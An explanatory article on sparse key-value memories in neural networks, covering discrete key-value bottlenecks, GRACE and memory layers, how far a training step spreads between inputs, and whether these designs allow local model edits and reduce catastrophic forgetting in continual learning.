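# Can sparse key-value memories make local edits to a trained neural network?

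## What is a key-value memory, and when is an edit local?

A key-value memory is a component of a neural network that stores information as pairs of vectors (lists of numbers), each made up of a key and a value. The key determines which inputs reach the pair, and the value is what the rest of the network then receives. A memory is sparse when each input reaches only a few of its many pairs. Researchers have built sparse memories into image classifiers and language models in the hope of making local edits, which change what a trained network does for some inputs without changing what it does for any others. Such edits are hard to make in ordinary neural networks.

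### Why a change to a dense network spreads

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Training runs an example through the network, measures the error in the output, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. In a dense network, nearly every output depends on nearly all the weights, so a shift made for one input also affects the calculations for other inputs.

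A training step meant to change a network's output for one input usually changes its outputs for other inputs too. For example, suppose a network has two weights and its output for an input $(x_1, x_2)$ is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. A training step on the input A = (0.9, 0.2) changes the weights by a multiple of A, so the output for any input changes in proportion to its dot product with A (multiply the matching coordinates and add). That product is 0.85 for A itself, 0.43 for B = (0.3, 0.8) and −0.55 for C = (−0.7, 0.4). If the step raises the output for A by 40, it also raises the output for B by about 20 and lowers the output for C by about 26. Only inputs at an exact right angle to A keep the same output. For a small step in a large network, the same rule holds approximately, with the gradients of the outputs (their sensitivities to each weight) in place of the inputs.

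Over many steps the damage can add up to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new data. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught a language model with 1.3 billion weights a sequence of 1,000 trivia facts, then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of questions. Training all the weights cut the score by 89%. LoRA, a popular method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices, still cut it by 71%. So training fewer weights does not help much if those weights still affect every input. The traditional remedy is to mix old data in with the new, but this requires keeping the old data, and the amount to rehearse grows as the model learns more.

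### Queries, keys and values

A key-value memory limits this sharing by selecting which stored values each input uses. The network turns the input into an internal vector, the query, and compares it with the stored keys. A key and its value together form an entry (papers also write "slot" or "pair"). A codebook is a set of entries that the network searches together. The search selects one or a few entries, and only their values go on to the rest of the network.

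Two lookup rules cover most of the designs. The simpler takes the nearest key. Träuble, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Discrete Key-Value Bottleneck*, measure the ordinary straight-line distance between the query $q$ and each key $k_i$, and pass on the value that belongs to the closest:

$$i^* = \arg\min_i \lVert q - k_i \rVert, \qquad \text{output} = v_{i^*}$$

The other rule, which Lin and colleagues use, blends several values. It scores every key by its dot product with the query, keeps the set $I$ of the $k$ highest-scoring entries, and converts their scores into positive shares that sum to one, a conversion known as softmax. The output is the average of the values, weighted by those shares:

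$$s_i = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_i}}{\sum_{j \in I} e^{q \cdot k_j}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_{i \in I} s_i v_i$$

In their model each search keeps 32 entries out of a million.

A nearest-key memory can also have a cut-off distance. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) introduced GRACE, an editing method in which every key has a radius. If the query falls outside the radius of its nearest key, the memory has no effect and the original network runs unchanged.

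### A memory with four entries

Suppose a codebook has keys at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), with the values 10, 20, 30 and 40. We use the inputs A, B and C from the two-weight network as queries, without a cut-off. We then change only the value of entry 1, from 10 to 50.

| Query | Nearest key | Output, nearest-key rule | Top two entries, with shares | Output, top-two rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
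| A = (0.9, 0.2) | entry 1 | 10 → 50 | 1 (0.67), 2 (0.33) | 13.3 → 40.0 |
| B = (0.3, 0.8) | entry 2 | 20 → 20 | 2 (0.62), 1 (0.38) | 16.2 → 31.3 |
| C = (−0.7, 0.4) | entry 3 | 30 → 30 | 3 (0.57), 2 (0.43) | 25.7 → 25.7 |

C does not change at all under either rule, whereas the dense network lowered it by 26. B changes under only one of the rules. A receives only two-thirds of the edit under the top-two rule, because entry 2 still contributes to the answer.

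The table illustrates that an edit can affect an input only if that input retrieves an edited entry. This follows from the arithmetic as long as the edit changes only the values, and not the keys or the part of the network that produces the queries. If training changes either of those, C may start to retrieve entry 1, and the guarantee no longer holds.

The arithmetic does not determine which inputs retrieve which entries. That depends on how the network arranges its internal vectors, especially on whether inputs that should change together have vectors that are close together. We therefore need experiments on retrieval to find out whether a sparse memory makes edits usefully local.

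### Collisions, misses and three measures of an edit

The table does not show whether B should change. If B rewords the question in A, it should change, and the nearest-key rule has failed because B did not reach the edited entry. This failure is called a miss. If B is an unrelated question, it should not change, and the top-two rule has caused a collision by letting B reach the edited entry. The vectors are the same in both cases, so distance alone cannot distinguish the two failures.

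Researchers score edits on three properties that correspond closely to these failures. Below, $f$ is the network before the edit, $f'$ is the network after it, $x$ is the edited input and $y$ is the intended output.

- **Reliability:** the edited input gets the intended output, $f'(x) = y$.
- **Generality:** other inputs with the same meaning get it too, $f'(x') = y$ for every paraphrase $x'$ of $x$.
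- **Locality:** unrelated inputs keep their old outputs, $f'(z) = f(z)$ for every unrelated $z$.

Papers usually report each as a success rate over a set of test prompts. Many call the second "generalization", and some define it more strictly. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, for example, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) want the model to use the new fact in multi-step reasoning. Recognising paraphrases is less demanding, but it is already hard to combine with locality.

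*Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing* (Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues, 2024) shows why with an example. Someone edits a language model's answer to "The twin city of Pittsburgh is" and stores the edit under the query that this prompt produces. The edit then applies to any prompt whose query falls within a set radius of the stored one. It should apply to the paraphrase "Pittsburgh is a twin city of" but not to "The twin city of Portsmouth is". A small radius excludes the paraphrase, while a larger one may include the Portsmouth prompt. If the Portsmouth prompt lies closer to the edit than the paraphrase does, no radius works, because any radius large enough to include the paraphrase also includes Portsmouth.

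That last case is common enough to matter. The vectors partly reflect shared words, while an editor would want them to reflect shared meaning. Rizwan and colleagues tested this on CounterFact, a benchmark of deliberately false facts, and found the lookalike closer than the paraphrase in 46% of cases for T5-small, 11% for Llama-2-7b and 10% for GPT2-XL. These are old models, one of them very small, and the researchers measured at an early layer, chosen because wording interfered less there than elsewhere. When they trained a small extra network to rearrange the vectors, the shares fell to 6.4%, 0% and 2.8%. Much of the conflict therefore comes from how the vectors are arranged, which training can improve.

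The scores of whole editing systems show the same tension. *WISE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls reliability, generality and locality an "impossible triangle" for existing methods when edits arrive one after another. After 1,000 edits to LLaMA-2-7B, GRACE scored 0.93 for reliability and 1.00 for locality, but only 0.08 for generality, because it had done little more than memorise the prompts. Ordinary training with a penalty on changes to important weights scored 0.76 for reliability and 0.69 for generality, but only 0.08 for locality. The paper's own system, also called WISE, sends edited questions through a separate copy of some of the weights. It scored 0.77 for reliability, 0.72 for generality and 1.00 for locality.

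"Impossible" now looks too strong. In *HoReN*, Fang, Xie and Ran (2026) report 0.99 for reliability, 0.93 for generality and 0.99 for locality after 1,000 edits to the newer LLaMA-3.1-8B. Their codebook compares the directions of vectors, ignoring their lengths, and moves each query slightly towards the stored keys before checking for a match. But both teams' figures come from ZsRE, a question-answering benchmark whose unrelated questions have little in common with the edits, so a near-perfect locality score there is little evidence about the Portsmouth case. Fang and colleagues also report gains on a harder benchmark, where the unrelated questions share subjects and relations with the edited facts.

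### Three reasons to edit

How much harm a miss or a collision does depends on what the edit is for. When the edit teaches the network something new, the main danger is that collisions damage what it could already do. There may be no old answer to overwrite, so a few misses mean only that the network has learned the new material incompletely. Misses matter more when the edit corrects a fact, because they leave the outdated answer in place and the model then gives contradictory answers depending on how the question is worded.

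Unlearning aims instead to remove the influence of certain training data (the forget set) while keeping the influence of the rest (the retain set). If an edit misses an input it should cover, the network leaks information it was meant to forget. Even perfect outputs may not be enough, because the information can remain inside the network after it stops appearing in the answers. Success at one of these aims is weak evidence of success at another. For example, Hartvigsen and colleagues tested GRACE on correcting errors and on keeping up with changing labels, but neither test shows whether anything was erased.

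### Kanerva's memory and its descendants

The idea of storing information where similar inputs can reach it is much older than language models. Pentti Kanerva proposed sparse distributed memory in 1988 as a mathematical model of human long-term memory. It has many storage locations, each with a long vector as its fixed address. To write, the memory activates the tiny fraction of locations whose addresses are similar enough to the incoming vector and adds the new content to what they already hold. To read, it activates locations in the same way and sums their contents.

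Writing adds to a location's contents without replacing them, so one location can hold several patterns. Bricken, Davies and colleagues (2023) explain in *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner* that recall still works despite these collisions, because the pattern stored closest to the query shares the most locations with it and so dominates the sum. Kanerva (2025), in *Autonomous Learning with High-Dimensional Computing Architecture Similar to von Neumann's*, attributes catastrophic forgetting partly to limited capacity and partly to training one undivided network. He proposes a memory whose contents can change while its addresses stay fixed, which should degrade gradually as it fills. Fixed addresses are fixed keys, the same condition that kept C unchanged in the four-entry example.

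Fixed random addresses fit real data badly, however, so Bricken and colleagues learned the addresses during training and kept only the most active units for each input, 10 out of 10,000. They trained the network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, two classes at a time, with 2,000 passes over each pair. It ended with 71% accuracy over all ten classes, against 21% for a standard network of the same width and 93% for one that saw every class together. Sparse activation had prevented much of the forgetting, but not all of it. Two years later, Lin and colleagues found a similar limit in a language model, which still forgot when they trained every entry that the new data retrieved. They attribute this to entries that do general work, such as helping with syntax, and are therefore retrieved for all sorts of inputs.

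Three newer designs use keys and values in trained networks. The discrete key-value bottleneck of Träuble and colleagues sits between a frozen encoder, a pretrained network whose weights no longer change, and a decoder that makes the prediction. It passes only the values of the nearest keys to the decoder. An added codebook such as GRACE attaches to one layer of a trained language model. It starts empty and gains or adjusts entries as corrections arrive. A memory layer, used by Lin and colleagues, replaces one of a language model's ordinary layers with a lookup in a large trainable table. The bottleneck sets its keys from unlabelled data before it learns its task, GRACE takes them from the prompts that needed correcting, and a memory layer learns them along with the rest of the language model.

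## How does a discrete key-value bottleneck confine an update?

The discrete key-value bottleneck is the easiest of the three designs to analyse, because training changes only the values. Träuble and colleagues built it for image classification, using a few hundred codebooks, each of which looks up one value per picture. How much a training step on one picture affects another depends on how many lookups they share. Because the keys are fixed, we can count the shared lookups before training.

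### From a picture to a prediction

Träuble and colleagues tried five encoders. One was ResNet50, a standard image network that had already learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With this encoder, a prediction takes six steps:

1. The encoder turns the picture $x$ into a vector $z$ of 2,048 numbers.
2. Each of $C$ fixed matrices of random numbers shrinks $z$ to a query of 14 numbers. There is one matrix, and so one query, for each codebook.
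3. Each codebook finds the key nearest to its query by straight-line distance.
4. The codebook returns the value stored with that key. A value here is ten numbers, one for each class.
5. The decoder averages the $C$ returned values, which gives ten class scores, known as logits.
6. Softmax converts the logits into probabilities.

In symbols, with $R_c$ for the random matrix of codebook $c$:

$$i_c(x) = \arg\min_i \lVert R_c z(x) - k_{c,i} \rVert, \qquad \ell(x) = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} v_{c,\,i_c(x)}, \qquad p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(\ell(x))$$

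The standard version has 256 codebooks of 4,096 entries, or 1,048,576 entries in total. Multiplying out the dimensions gives the size of each part:

| Part | Calculation | Numbers stored | Changes in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 256 × 4,096 × 10 | 10,485,760 | yes |
| Keys | 256 × 4,096 × 14 | 14,680,064 | no |
| Random matrices (ResNet50) | 256 × 14 × 2,048 | 7,340,032 | no |

A linear probe, a single layer of weights trained on the encoder's output, would need only 20,490 weights for the same task. The bottleneck has about 500 times as many trainable numbers. Each picture uses only 2,560 of them, or one in 4,096, whereas it would use nearly all the weights in a linear probe.

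The bottleneck uses many codebooks because a single one cannot distinguish pictures that map to the same key. *Parametric Multimodal User Memory* (2026) describes a system for remembering people's faces that assigned each face to one code in a codebook. With 300 people registered, the system's first guess was right only 6% to 7% of the time, whereas comparing the encoder's original vectors gave 73%. Two people who shared a code were impossible to tell apart, but shared codes cannot be the whole explanation for the low accuracy, since expanding the codebook from 128 codes to 1,024 did not help.

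Two pictures can map to the same key in some of the 256 codebooks and to different keys in others. Each random matrix reduces the same vector to a different set of 14 numbers, so each codebook divides up the pictures differently. James Albus used a similar arrangement in a robot controller in 1975. He laid several overlapping grids over the input space, added up the weights of the cells containing an input, and trained only those weights. The bottleneck replaces his regular grids with keys positioned according to the data.

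The random matrices also discard a lot of information. A matrix that turns 2,048 numbers into 14 ignores at least 2,034 independent directions, and changing $z$ along any of them does not change the query. Träuble and colleagues see this as an advantage when inputs shift, because the picture then keeps its old key, as their theorem on shifted inputs requires. But a real difference between two classes can also disappear from a codebook if it lies mostly in the ignored directions.

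### Placing the keys without labels

A key is useful only if queries fall near it. If most keys were far from any query, nearly all pictures would share the few keys near queries. Träuble and colleagues therefore ran unlabelled pictures through the frozen encoder and let the keys move towards the resulting queries. For most encoders they used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs whose classes do not overlap with the ten they later taught the model.

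The method comes from *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (2017), which adapts a clustering procedure called k-means. In k-means, each cluster centre moves to the average of the points nearest to it. That requires all the points at once, whereas networks process data in small batches, so the adapted version keeps moving averages that give recent batches more weight. Let $n_i$ be the number of queries in the current batch that are nearest to key $i$, and let $q_{i,1}, \dots, q_{i,n_i}$ be those queries. The procedure updates a running count $N_i$ and a running sum $S_i$, and puts the key at their ratio:

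$$N_i \leftarrow \gamma N_i + (1-\gamma)\, n_i, \qquad S_i \leftarrow \gamma S_i + (1-\gamma)\sum_{j=1}^{n_i} q_{i,j}, \qquad k_i = \frac{S_i}{N_i}$$

Träuble and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.95. Suppose a two-dimensional key lies at (0.50, 0.50) with a running count of 1, and two queries in the next batch map to it, at (0.9, 0.5) and (0.7, 0.3). The count becomes 0.95 + 0.05 × 2 = 1.05, the sum becomes (0.555, 0.515), and the key moves to (0.53, 0.49), a small step towards the queries' average of (0.8, 0.4). If no queries in a batch map to the key, its count and sum shrink by the same factor and it stays where it is.

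A key that starts in an empty region would therefore stay there for good. To prevent this, Träuble and colleagues move any key whose running count falls too low to the position of a randomly chosen query. The threshold is a tenth of the average number of queries per key. With 256 pictures in a batch and 4,096 keys, the average is 0.0625 and the threshold is 0.00625. A key that had been receiving the average number of queries and then received none would fall below the threshold after 45 batches. *InsightTok* (2026), a system that turns images into discrete codes, uses the same kind of restart because some codes drift away from the data during training and the encoder's outputs then rarely select them.

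The keys stay fixed after ten passes through CIFAR-100. They covered the CIFAR-10 images used in later training reasonably well but unevenly. With the ResNet50 encoder, about 28% of the keys were never the nearest key to any of those images. Träuble and colleagues suggest that some keys had settled on features found in CIFAR-100 but not in CIFAR-10. Unused keys do no harm, but they leave fewer entries for telling the images apart.

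The number of dimensions matters too. If there are too few, the keys crowd together and different classes share them by accident, but adding too many means more data is needed to cover the space. In the paper's tests, about 8 to 12 dimensions worked best, slightly fewer than the 14 in the standard version.

### Why training cannot move the keys

Training adjusts a parameter only if a small change in it would change the error. The keys' positions determine which entry is nearest to the query, but only that entry's value goes on to the decoder. Unless the query lies exactly on the boundary between two keys, moving a key very slightly changes neither the selected entry nor the output, so the gradient of the error with respect to the key is zero. For the same reason, training on the classification error could not adjust the encoder through this lookup even if the encoder's weights were free to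 change.

Earlier discrete bottlenecks used the same vector to match inputs and to pass information to the decoder. Training such a vector to improve the output also changes which inputs match it. Separate keys and values avoid this problem, and Träuble and colleagues call the separation essential.

The moving averages do not depend on gradients, however, so they could continue during later training unless someone stopped them. The keys would then follow the new data, and old pictures would start to pick entries that had been trained on something else. Diera, Galke and colleagues (2024) tested roughly this in *Efficient Continual Learning for Small Language Models with a Discrete Key-Value Bottleneck*. They attached the bottleneck to BERT, an older language encoder, and taught it ten tasks in a row. Each task was to tell two kinds of newsgroup post apart, so guessing would give 50%. Average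 accuracy at the end was 97.1% when they placed the keys once using posts from all ten tasks, and 96.3% when they placed them once using Wikipedia text. When they readjusted the keys before each task using only that task's posts, it fell to 59.7%. Accuracy on earlier tasks had dropped by an average of 28 points since the model learned them, compared with less than 0.3 points when the keys stayed fixed.

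### How far one training step spreads

We can now calculate exactly what a training step on a picture $x$ does to another picture $x'$. Let $g$ be the gradient of the error with respect to the logits of $x$. For the usual classification error, $g$ is the predicted probabilities minus the target ones. The logits are an average of $C$ values, so each fetched value receives a gradient of $g/C$. A step with learning rate $\eta$ therefore changes each of these $C$ values by

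$$\Delta v = -\frac{\eta}{C}\, g$$

and leaves all the others unchanged. Since all $C$ values behind the prediction for $x$ move by this amount, so does their average:

$$\Delta \ell(x) = \frac{1}{C} \cdot C \cdot \Delta v = -\frac{\eta}{C}\, g$$

Now suppose that $x'$ picks the same key as $x$ in $m$ of the $C$ codebooks. Only $m$ of the values behind its prediction have changed, so

$$\Delta \ell(x') = \frac{1}{C} \cdot m \cdot \Delta v = \frac{m}{C}\, \Delta \ell(x)$$

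The logits of $x'$ move in the same direction as those of $x$, but only $m/C$ as far. This is exact for steps of any size because the logits are a plain average of the values. It also holds for any number of steps on $x$ because $m$ never changes.

Suppose the only classes are truck and cat, and training on a truck $x$ raises its truck logit by 4 relative to its cat logit. The other picture, $x'$, is a cat whose predicted probability of being a truck was 10% before the update.

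| Shared keys, out of 256 | Fraction $m/C$ | Change in the gap for $x'$ | Truck probability for $x'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10% → 10% |
| 16 | 1/16 | 0.25 | 10% → 12.5% |
| 256 | 1 | 4 | 10% → 86% |

If the cat and the truck share no keys, an update on the truck leaves the model's output for the cat unchanged. If they share 16 of their 256 keys, the output for the cat changes slightly. If they share all 256, the model cannot tell them apart, however long it trains.

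Shared keys cause collisions, but they also let the model generalize. If $x'$ were another truck, we would want it to share many keys with $x$ so that the model learned something about trucks in general. If keys were assigned at random, two pictures would agree in only 256/4,096 = 0.06 codebooks on average, and training on one would teach the model almost nothing about the other. Useful learning therefore depends on similar pictures sharing far more keys than they would by chance.

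*Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022) gives the general form of the dot-product rule for dense networks. A matrix called the neural tangent kernel replaces the dot product and measures how much two inputs' logits depend on the same weights. In an ordinary network this matrix can change during training, so two inputs that hardly affect each other at first may interfere later. For the bottleneck, the matrix is $m/C^2$ times the identity, and it stays constant because the keys are frozen.

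Small effects can still add up when the model trains on many pictures. Suppose 1,000 steps on different trucks each move the truck's own logits by 0.01, and each truck shares 16 keys with the same cat. If all the steps push in the same direction, the cat's logits move by 1,000 × 0.01 × 1/16 = 0.625, more than any single truck's logits moved. Sharing is common in practice. With the ResNet50 encoder, Träuble and colleagues found that the model fetched most entries between 10,000 and 150,000 times over training. Each picture came up 2,000 times, so each of those entries served roughly 5 to 75 pictures. To predict forgetting, we would need to know how many keys a typical cat shares with a typical truck, which we can't work out from these counts.

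### When sharing makes some forgetting unavoidable

The bottleneck is in effect a linear classifier. Its features for each picture are 1,048,576 numbers, one for each entry, with 1/256 for the selected entries and 0 for the rest. The logits are sums of these features weighted by the stored values. A linear probe works the same way, but its features are the encoder's 2,048 outputs, most of which are active for most pictures.

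Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, works out how much such a classifier forgets under squared error. If $\varphi(x)$ is the list of features, $\Delta$ is the total change in the weights from learning a new task, and the old task's error was as low as it could go, then that error rises by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top \Sigma_A\, \Delta, \qquad \Sigma_A = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim A}\big[\varphi(x)\,\varphi(x)^\top\big]$$

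where the average runs over the old task's inputs. The increase is zero only if $\Delta$ avoids every direction that the old inputs make active. New pictures that reach none of the old pictures' entries meet this condition automatically. If the two tasks require different weights along a direction that both use, no update can fit the new task perfectly without making the old one worse. A cat and a truck that share all 256 keys are an example, because the same values cannot give both answers.

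If the pictures share 16 of their 256 keys, the model could in principle learn everything it needs about the truck by changing only the other 240 values, without affecting how it classifies the cat. Ordinary training instead changes all 256 values by the same amount, including the 16 that the model also uses for the cat. Some of the forgetting in a bottleneck may therefore come from the training rule rather than from any real conflict between the classes.

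### What the calculation assumes

Like the guarantee in the four-entry example, the $m/C$ rule holds only if the keys and everything that produces the queries stay fixed. It also requires each codebook to return a single value. When a lookup blends several values, the effect of one input's update on another input depends on how much weight both give to the same entries. Under the top-two rule in that example, inputs A and B both retrieved entries 1 and 2, but in different proportions. If those proportions stayed fixed, a gradient step on A would move the output for B 82% as far as the output for A, even though the two inputs have different nearest keys.

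Whether an update stays confined also depends on the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes. Träuble and colleagues used plain gradient descent. Many optimisers add momentum, which repeats part of earlier changes and so keeps moving a value after the model has stopped fetching it. Some also add weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step. Diera and colleagues used AdamW, which usually does both. At their settings for the averaging decoder (learning rate 0.1, decay 0.01), a value that no input reached would shrink to 37% of its size after 1,000 steps. If all the values behind a prediction shrink equally, the model becomes less confident but its top class stays the same. The balance between the classes can change, however, if training is still changing some of those values.

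The assumption that people are most likely to give up is the averaging decoder, because a decoder with weights of its own can fit the data better. Suppose the decoder multiplies the averaged value $\bar v$ by a trained matrix $W$, so that $\ell(x) = W\bar v(x)$. A step on $x$ now changes $W$ too, and this alone moves the logits of $x'$ by

$$-\eta\,\big(\bar v(x) \cdot \bar v(x')\big)\, g$$

This expression does not contain $m$, so two pictures that share no keys still affect each other unless their averaged values are at right angles. The memory remains sparse, but every prediction then passes through a dense layer, which spreads the update as dense networks normally do. Keeping $W$ fixed during later training restores the guarantee that the prediction for a picture with no shared keys does not change.

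Diera and colleagues compared the two kinds of decoder. When they trained their model on all the classes together, the trained decoder reached 77.8% accuracy on the newsgroup posts, against 73.5% for averaging. Averaging did better when tasks arrived one after another. On ten sets of product reviews, with a single decoder for all of them and keys placed on Wikipedia text, averaging scored 82.1% and the trained decoder 71.7%. Accuracy on earlier sets fell by 1.2 points with averaging and by 6.2 with the trained decoder.

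Placing the keys on the reviews themselves nearly eliminated that difference, with falls of 0.9 and 1.0 points. All ten sets used the same two labels, positive and negative, so the decoder may have needed little change to handle new reviews. A shared decoder would have to change more if the sequence kept introducing new classes.

### A demonstration in two dimensions

Träuble and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a simple classification problem. The inputs are points in a square, grouped into eight clusters, one for each class. Training has four stages. In each stage, the model trains for 1,000 steps on 100 examples from two new classes, which do not appear in later stages.

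They first trained a linear probe and a small network with one hidden layer of 32 units. At the end of each stage, both had fitted the two newest classes and overwritten what they had learned about the others. For the linear probe, the dot-product rule explains why. All the points have positive coordinates, so the dot product of any two is positive. A step that raises the score of a new class at one point therefore raises it across the whole square and also lowers the scores of the absent classes there.

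The bottleneck had one codebook with 400 entries, and needed no encoder or random matrices because the inputs were already two-dimensional. The researchers scattered the keys at random over the square without looking at the data, then trained only the values, using the same error measure and optimiser as before. Each new stage changed the predictions around its own clusters and left the earlier predictions in place. After the fourth stage, the model still had the right regions for all eight classes.

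With a single codebook, $m$ can only be 0 or 1, so a training step affects another point either fully or not at all. This protects old classes well, but if no training example picked a point's nearest key, the prediction for that point comes from untrained random values. The researchers therefore deleted the unused entries after training. Those points then go to the nearest trained key, and training examples are unaffected because none had picked a deleted entry.

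A second version divided the 400 entries among 20 codebooks of 20, each with its own random matrix. Each codebook split the square much more coarsely, so points from different classes were more likely to share some of their keys. This version worked as well as the first.

However, the clusters were well separated, and 400 random keys divide a square into regions about a twentieth as wide as the square. Few regions could contain points from two classes, so in the first version most pairs of classes shared no keys from the start. Real photographs are a harder test because the encoder can represent a cat and a dog similarly.

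## Does the bottleneck stop a classifier forgetting old classes as it learns new ones?

In tests on photographs, a classifier with a discrete key-value bottleneck was almost equally accurate whether it learned the classes in sequence or all mixed together. Ordinary classifiers on the same frozen encoders forgot earlier classes badly. But some simpler classifiers also avoid forgetting on a frozen encoder, because the order of the training data doesn't affect the result.

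### Learning two classes at a time

Träuble and colleagues used the same CIFAR-10 test as Bricken and colleagues, training a model on five pairs of classes in turn, with 2,000 passes over each pair. They didn't mix in pictures from earlier pairs or give the model any signal when the classes changed. At the end, the model had to choose among all ten classes. They repeated each test five times, with a different split into pairs each time.

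So many passes make this a severe test. A standard network scored 21%, about what a model would get if it knew only the last two classes. Träuble and colleagues later ran longer sequences with more classes, again two at a time. The table gives the bottleneck's final accuracy.

| Encoder and its pretraining | CIFAR-10 (5 steps) | CIFAR-100 (50 steps) | ImageNet (500 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, CLIP (images with captions) | 91.3% | 64% | 49.0% |
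| ResNet50, labelled ImageNet | 81.5% | 54.7% | – |
| ConvMixer, ImageNet at 32 × 32 pixels | 77.3% | – | – |
| ResNet50 at double width, SwAV (no labels) | 66.3% | – | – |
| ResNet50, DINO (no labels) | 62.5% | – | – |

The ConvMixer result can be compared directly with the sparse-distributed-memory network of Bricken and colleagues, which scored 71% on the same features. The comparison on CIFAR-100 is less fair because their network, which scored 43%, still used ConvMixer features, while the bottleneck used two other encoders. The choice of encoder makes a large difference, with scores on CIFAR-10 varying by 29 points between encoders. Some of that spread may come from the choice of layer, since Träuble and colleagues took the SwAV and DINO features from an intermediate layer.

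Two methods did better than the bottleneck on the ConvMixer features, but under easier conditions. Bricken and colleagues raised their own network's score to 86% by adding elastic weight consolidation, a penalty on changing the weights that mattered most for earlier classes. This method needs a signal marking when one pair ends and the next begins. They also tested FlyModel, a classifier based on the smell circuits of fruit flies, which scored 82% after a single pass over each pair. When Träuble and colleagues gave FlyModel 2,000 passes per pair, it forgot the earlier classes and eventually stopped learning new ones. The bottleneck handles many passes better, but someone who only wanted an accurate classifier could stop training FlyModel after one.

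### Why the order made so little difference

With each of the five encoders, the bottleneck reached the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 whether Träuble and colleagues trained it on the classes in sequence or all mixed together. On ImageNet, it scored 49.0% with the classes in sequence and 49.9% with them mixed. With the ConvMixer encoder, accuracy was also similar whether the classes came one at a time, in pairs or in fives.

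The researchers then compared the stored values. They added up the absolute differences between the values learned in sequence and those learned on mixed data, and divided by the total size of the values. The result was about 2% for four of the encoders and 3% for ConvMixer. Training in sequence had apparently produced almost the same memory as training on mixed data, as well as an equally good score.

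These percentages probably understate the difference in what the two models learned. If both runs started from the same random values, the 28% of entries that training never reached with ResNet50 are identical in both, so they add to the total but not to the difference. Leaving them out would raise the ResNet50 figure from 2.2% to about 3%, if their values are of typical size. The starting values of the other entries also dilute the difference, by an unknown amount. The matching accuracies are therefore stronger evidence.

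Träuble and colleagues suggest that the order matters so little because the keys are fixed and plain gradient descent gives each value roughly the same gradients throughout training. Their settings help to explain why the gradients would change so little. They used a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.3, $C$ = 256 codebooks and batches of $B$ = 256 pictures. If the error is an average over the batch, as is standard, one lookup changes a value by

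$$\Delta v = -\frac{\eta}{CB}\,g, \qquad \frac{\eta}{CB} = \frac{0.3}{256 \times 256} \approx 0.0000046$$

where $g$ is again the predicted probabilities minus the target ones. No number in $g$ can exceed 1 in size. Even an entry that the model fetched 150,000 times, the top of the usual range, would therefore move by less than 0.7. If every value behind a prediction moved that far in favour of one class, the model would still consider that class only about twice as likely as any other.

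By this estimate, the predictions stay fairly close to where they started, and so does $g$. Each picture then adds nearly the same amount to its values whether it comes early or late, so the order of the pictures hardly affects the total. The result is therefore partly due to small training steps. With a much higher learning rate, the predictions would move further, and the order should begin to matter for entries that several classes share.

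The optimiser can also matter. Bricken and colleagues tested several on a smaller version of their sparse network, with 1,000 units. It scored 63% with plain gradient descent, 54% with momentum and 23% with Adam, which divides each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes. That average shrinks while a unit is inactive, so the unit's next step can be far too large.

### How many entries the memory needs

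Träuble and colleagues varied the size of the memory using the ResNet50 encoder. Cutting each codebook from 4,096 entries to 1,024 lowered accuracy only slightly. Accuracy was still rising at the largest memory size they tried, and adding codebooks helped slightly more than adding entries to each one. Keys of 8 to 12 numbers worked best, and Diera and colleagues found the same when they repeated the test on text.

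The idle keys, 28% of the total, lie where there are few or no pictures, while other keys each serve many. Adding entries presumably helps by dividing the crowded regions more finely, even if some of the new entries are never used.

Training in sequence did worse than training on mixed data once each codebook had 256 entries or fewer. Träuble and colleagues think this is because more classes then share each entry. A mixed batch balances the changes those classes need, but when classes are trained in sequence, the newest one changes the shared entries last.

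Smaller codebooks also make each value move further. The 50,000 training pictures, shown 2,000 times each, require 100 million lookups per codebook. That is about 24,000 lookups per entry with 4,096 entries, but 390,000 with 256. By the same estimate as before, the limit on how far an average value can move rises from 0.11 to 1.8, enough to change the predictions and gradients noticeably. Sharing and movement increase together in this experiment, so we cannot tell which of them causes the gap.

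Other sparse memories also improve with size. Bricken and colleagues found that enlarging FlyModel from 1,000 to 10,000 units raised its accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 36% to 58%.

### The cost in accuracy

Classes can share keys whatever the order of training, so the bottleneck can lose accuracy even when the classes are mixed. Träuble and colleagues therefore compare it with a linear probe trained on mixed data, and treat the probe's accuracy as an upper limit. They acknowledge that the probe can do better, but they show its accuracy only in a plot.

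Bricken and colleagues reached 93% by training a network on all the classes at once, 16 points more than the bottleneck scored on the same ConvMixer features. That gap is a rough estimate of the accuracy lost with the bottleneck. Their network is more flexible than a linear probe, so the gap to a probe may be smaller.

Diera and colleagues directly compared the bottleneck with a linear classifier, using newsgroup posts from 20 classes in mixed order. BERT produces one vector for each token (a word or part of a word). When they averaged these vectors before the lookup, the bottleneck with an averaging decoder scored 55.9%. A linear classifier on frozen BERT scored 72.1%, so the bottleneck again lowered the score by 16 points.

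That loss disappeared when they looked up each token separately and averaged the values afterwards. The bottleneck then scored 73.5%, slightly more than the linear classifier but well below the 84.1% they got by training all of BERT. Averaging first had apparently removed information that the lookups could use. Träuble and colleagues also averaged over the regions of each picture before the lookup, so looking up each region separately might recover some accuracy for images too.

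### Classifiers that give the same answer in any order

Freezing the encoder prevents forgetting in the features, but not in the classifier that uses them. The linear probes of Träuble and colleagues used the same frozen features as the bottleneck and still forgot. This doesn't show that a linear classifier has to forget, since the problem may only be that gradient descent is a bad way to train one in sequence.

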